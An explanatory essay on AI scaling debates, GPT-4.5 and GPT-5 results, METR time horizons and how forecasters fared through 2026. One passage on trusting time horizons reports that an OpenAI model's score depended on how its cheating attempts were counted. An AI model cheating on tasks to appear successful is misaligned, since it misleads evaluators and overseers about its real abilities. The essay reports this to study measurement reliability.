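Orion probably didn't show that scaling had hit a wall. When Kantrowitz asked whether returns were tailing off, Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns", and added that GPT-4.5 had matched OpenAI's projections from earlier models. The staff on the podcast also described test loss as predictable.

Altman had already posted "there is no wall" on 14 November 2024 (O'Toole, *AI Quotation of the Year*, 2024). According to Time, he was replying to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had claimed to have been right in predicting diminishing returns. Altman gave no evidence in the post. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was more careful that month. In a Bloomberg article excerpted by Willison (2024), he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

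All of these people had a commercial interest in scaling, and a published loss curve for GPT-4.5 would be much better evidence than their word. The best evidence on the other side is a mid-2025 report by The Information, summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*. According to that report, some of OpenAI's changes to pretraining had worked on small models but not on large ones. Orion could therefore have fallen short of OpenAI's hopes even if the basic scaling law held. This is hard to reconcile with Chen's claim that the model matched OpenAI's projections, unless those projections already allowed for the failed changes.

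### Did lower loss stop making models more useful?

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Marcus thought Orion had shown this. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, published on the day of Altman's roadmap, he argued that OpenAI had every reason to release a GPT-5 and would have used the name if Orion had deserved it. He concluded that Orion had never met the expectations created by scaling laws. He did not think AI would stop improving, and he still considered scaling useful.

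Marcus was probably right that Orion disappointed OpenAI, but that does not show that the model fell below the scaling trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to test whether it did. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta built them at about the same time, they differed mainly in how much computing power went into pretraining. tmychow fitted a curve to their benchmark scores, extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated computing power, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the curve.

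This is decent evidence that extra pretraining still improved abilities at about the usual rate, but the curve had to be extended well beyond the largest Llama model, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used. Post-training had also improved, which a commenter on the post pointed out makes generations of models hard to compare. Better post-training could have hidden a weaker return from pretraining.

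GPT-4.5 felt disappointing partly because OpenAI had kept improving its cheaper models. People compared it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models, but a comparison with the original GPT-4 would have made the gain look larger. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. That is a real improvement, but few customers would pay 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price for it.

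### Did data or money run out?

This version of the claim has the most support. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left to start his own company, told a conference in December 2024 that data was not growing "because we have but one internet", and called it "the fossil fuel of AI". He had also told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had leveled off, according to CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*.

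His argument follows from how developers divide computing power between model size and data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that for every fourfold increase in computing power, a developer should double both the size of the model and the amount of data. A tenfold increase therefore requires about 3.2 times as much data, and a hundredfold increase requires 10 times as much. GPT-4 was trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, so a model trained with 100 times the computing power would need about 130 trillion. The paper tested only much smaller models, so this is a rough guide.

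OpenAI tried to fill the gap by paying programmers and mathematicians to write new material. The Journal estimated that a thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At that rate, matching GPT-4's training data would take more than 5,000 years, so the new material could improve the data's quality but add little to its quantity. On the podcast, OpenAI's staff confirmed that data limited some aspects of GPT-4.5, whereas computing power had limited earlier models. They expected progress to come from many small improvements in how much a model learns from each piece of text.

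OpenAI was also short of computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run that continued the old scaling trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have used about half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments.

"Wall" is too strong a word for these shortages. They made larger runs slower and more expensive, but developers could ease them by building data centers and finding better methods.

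### Reasoning models and GPT-5's training

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the day the Journal's article appeared. Many researchers took its results as proof that progress had moved from pretraining to reasoning. Noam Brown, who helped create o1, called the extra computing power that a reasoning model uses while answering a "new dimension for scaling". In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks. He considered it false once reasoning was included.

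OpenAI had already changed its priorities by 31 October, when Altman told a Reddit user who asked about GPT-5 that "we are prioritizing shipping o1 and its successors", as The Information reported. But when OpenAI turned o3, one of those successors, into a version for ChatGPT, the gains it had published largely disappeared, two people involved in the work told The Information.

GPT-5 was the result of this change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-number GPT had used about 100 times as much as the last. OpenAI has not published the figures.

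In Epoch AI's explanation, developers until 2024 typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on the training that came after it. If a model cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further, tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the later training would add only $4 million. The new reasoning methods made the cheaper option at least as useful as the expensive one. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and still get the same performance.

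OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because experiments on a large one would have taken too much time and computing power, and because competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. OpenAI also did not have enough suitable problems to train on.

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The comparison also depends on what counts as training. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's computing power arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

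### Larger pretraining runs after GPT-4.5

Other developers' large models had mixed results in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used far more computing power than GPT-4 but did not clearly beat its best competitors. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much computing power for training.

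These cases show that a large pretraining run was not enough to produce the best model. They do not measure what the extra pretraining added, because the companies also differed in their data, methods and later training. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" while its competitors worked on better algorithms.

Several specialists expected large runs to return. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" and would pick up again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this would happen soon, because spending on reasoning was growing so fast that within about a year it would match the cost of pretraining and no longer be the cheap option. It therefore predicted GPT-6 would probably use more training computing power than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected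 no pretraining run before 2027 on the scale once assumed for GPT-5.

GPT-6 has since come out, and AI models as a whole have improved very quickly, so progress clearly did not stop overall. But these gains may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. To measure the gains from pretraining alone, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their pretraining, as the Llama 3 models roughly did.

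## Did GPT-5 do what people had predicted?

GPT-5 was far more capable than GPT-4, as OpenAI had promised, but only slightly better than o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. OpenAI did not claim that it was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people. The small gain over o3 helped persuade some forecasters that progress would be slower than they had thought, but they were wrong, at least about coding, mathematics and other tasks whose results a computer can check.

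### What people predicted

Most predictions about GPT-5's abilities were vague, and some were rumors that outsiders passed on.

| Date | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Siqi Chen, a start-up founder | OpenAI expects GPT-5 to finish training in December and to be AGI | Wrong on both counts |
| March 2024 | Gary Marcus | No GPT-5 in 2024, or a disappointing one | Right |
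| 26 April 2024 | David Sacks, an investor, on the *All-In* podcast | "Amazing", a big improvement over GPT-4, and due "any day, week or month" | Right about the improvement, but 15 months early |
| June 2024 | Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer | "Ph.D.-level" intelligence in specific tasks by late 2025 or early 2026 | Right, but earlier models got there first |
| 12 February 2025 | Gary Marcus | If OpenAI had called Orion GPT-5, many people would have asked "is that all there is?" | Impossible to score |

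Chen soon clarified that only some people at OpenAI believed GPT-5 would be AGI. Sixteen traders bet in 2025 on Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which resolved "no" on 8 August. The outcome depended only on what OpenAI said at the launch, so traders were partly betting on the company's marketing.

On Manifold, 46 traders bet on whether GPT-5 would make the site's users think AGI was closer. The market was to resolve "yes" if the odds of an AI passing a demanding version of the Turing test by the end of 2029 rose at all in the month after the launch. It should have settled in September 2025, but in May 2026 it was still open at 11%. That low probability suggests that the odds did not rise. This would mean only that GPT-5 was no better than traders had expected, because the odds before the launch already reflected their expectations.

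Murati's forecast, as reported second-hand on Manifold, came true on at least one test. Human experts score up to about 74% on the science test GPQA, and GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer, scored 88.4%. But o3-mini had already scored higher than the experts in January 2025.

Sacks called his information "scuttlebutt", so he is only partly to blame for the date. The rumor may have been about GPT-4o, which came out 17 days later.

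Marcus did best of the four, though his 2024 prediction was fairly safe because either a delay or a disappointment would have made it true. His remark about Orion, "is that all there is?", referred to a name that OpenAI never gave GPT-5, but it is a fair summary of how many people reacted to GPT-5.

Most numerical forecasts were about the best AI model at a certain date, not GPT-5 specifically. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, predicted that the best model would fix 85% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that GPT-5 had scored only about 75%. No model reached 85% by the end of 2025.

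### What GPT-5 scored

OpenAI reported record scores for GPT-5 in several fields, including 84.2% on MMMU, which tests questions about images, and 46.2% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions. GPT-5's lead over competitors was often tiny. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that it scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and that it did worse than competing models on some independent tests of abstract reasoning.

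The evaluator METR, which had access to the model for four weeks before the release, measured its "time horizon" at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This is the length of software task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. It does not mean that GPT-5 worked for that long. To find it, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written like this, where *p* is the chance of completing a task of length *t*:

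$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. METR also reports the task length at which the chance is 80%, which was 25 minutes for GPT-5.

### Compared with what?

The table compares GPT-5 with o3 and with GPT-4, or with the later GPT-4o where that is the closest available comparison.

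| Measure | GPT-4 or GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 50% success | 5 minutes (GPT-4) | 1 hour 32 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 1 minute (GPT-4) | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.7% (GPT-4o) | 71.7% | 74.9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | 88.9% | 94.6% |

The o3 score on SWE-bench comes from OpenAI's December 2024 preview. GPT-4o's AIME score is from the 2024 exam, while the scores for the other two models are from the 2025 exam. These differences are too small to matter here.

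GPT-5's time horizon was 27 times GPT-4's but only 1.5 times o3's. o3 had already made about 93% of the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on both SWE-bench and AIME. For a task that takes a person 2 hours 17 minutes, METR's formula and the horizons in the table give a success rate of 50% for GPT-5, about 41% for o3 and about 5% for GPT-4.

But the pace of improvement was nearly the same in both comparisons. The increase from 5 minutes to 137 took 877 days, a doubling about every 184 days, and the increase from o3's 92 minutes to 137 took 113 days, a doubling about every 197 days. GPT-5 looked like a small step mainly because OpenAI had released o3 so recently. If OpenAI had released no reasoning models before August 2025, GPT-5 would have looked like the biggest advance in the company's history.

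The o3 comparison also depends on a difference smaller than the measurement error. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor released in November 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

### The reception

Many users were unhappy with GPT-5. OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT at launch, and people who liked GPT-4o's manner demanded that model back. Altman agreed the next day to restore it for paying users. He also admitted that GPT-5's router had failed for part of launch day, making the system seem much less intelligent than it was. Developers complained about cost and performance.

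In *GPT-5*, Wildeford called the release a small step for intelligence but a giant leap for normal people. In his view, o1 and o3 had brought the real shocks since GPT-4, and the other releases were more incremental. The "giant leap" makes sense because most people had never used o3, and nearly all of them would have been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o. A few days after the launch, Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%.

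### What forecasters concluded in August 2025

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer term. Progress had sped up, but without a very large jump. He had earlier seen good arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then, about 3.5 times GPT-5's. He also thought the speed-up might be a one-time gain from o3.

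Greenblatt therefore expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model, since OpenAI might have aimed for the smallest model that could match its competitors. OpenAI does seem to have done this, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Greenblatt replied in a comment on the Redwood Research (2025) post that most of the update came from 2025 as a whole, and that GPT-5 had just prompted him to write it up.

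Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the answers 421 people gave to a survey around the start of 2025. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. About three quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more bullish about AI than the general public.

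| Question | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

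Some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, when the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath. Their median forecasts were close on most of the tests, too low on Cybench and far too low on revenue. SWE-bench Verified was the only test where their median forecast was too high. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

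These results make AI progress in 2025 look faster than it did in August. The very fast scenario that Greenblatt had just judged too optimistic arrived about six months late. It had included a Cybench score of perhaps 75% to 80%, which models passed by the end of 2025, and an 8-hour horizon, which they passed in February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

### How those conclusions have held up

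METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, the horizon grows about 100-fold in two years, compared with about 20-fold if it doubles every 170 days.

Greenblatt's figure of 170 days was almost exactly halfway between the pace of 2025 and the long-run average. Todd (2026) describes making the same mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace between the two trends, but the faster one continued. Choosing a midpoint was reasonable with so little data, and it would have been right if o3 had been a one-time jump.

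Todd made his formal forecasts after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, the month GPT-5 came out. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. Models reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025 about eight months before Todd made his prediction.

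Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

Mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted it in July 2025, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure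 fantasy". Marcus was right that GPT-5 would disappoint people, but that did not make him a reliable guide to what AI would do next.

Todd's review probably overstates somewhat how wrong forecasters were overall, because it relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fastest. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by 2026.

Readers who used GPT-5 as evidence against *AI 2027* were right about 2025. One commenter on tdo's post doubted that any model would reach an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of that year, as the scenario's fastest curve implied, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 1 hour in February 2026. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd later put it at 70% to 90%. Progress was slower than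 the most aggressive well-known scenario predicted but faster than almost everyone else expected.

People kept expecting a slowdown after GPT-5. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November 2026.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, corrected her forecast in the opposite direction. In January 2026 she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered this much too conservative. By November the best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, so her first forecast now looks quite good, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

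### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make individual horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The way cheating is scored can also change a model's horizon. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026, was 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

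The trend may also be a poor guide to work that is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI capabilities clearly began to accelerate around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

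Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company cannot overturn a trend across models released since 2019, but they are a good reason not to take a 27-hour horizon to mean that AI can do 27 hours of ordinary office work.
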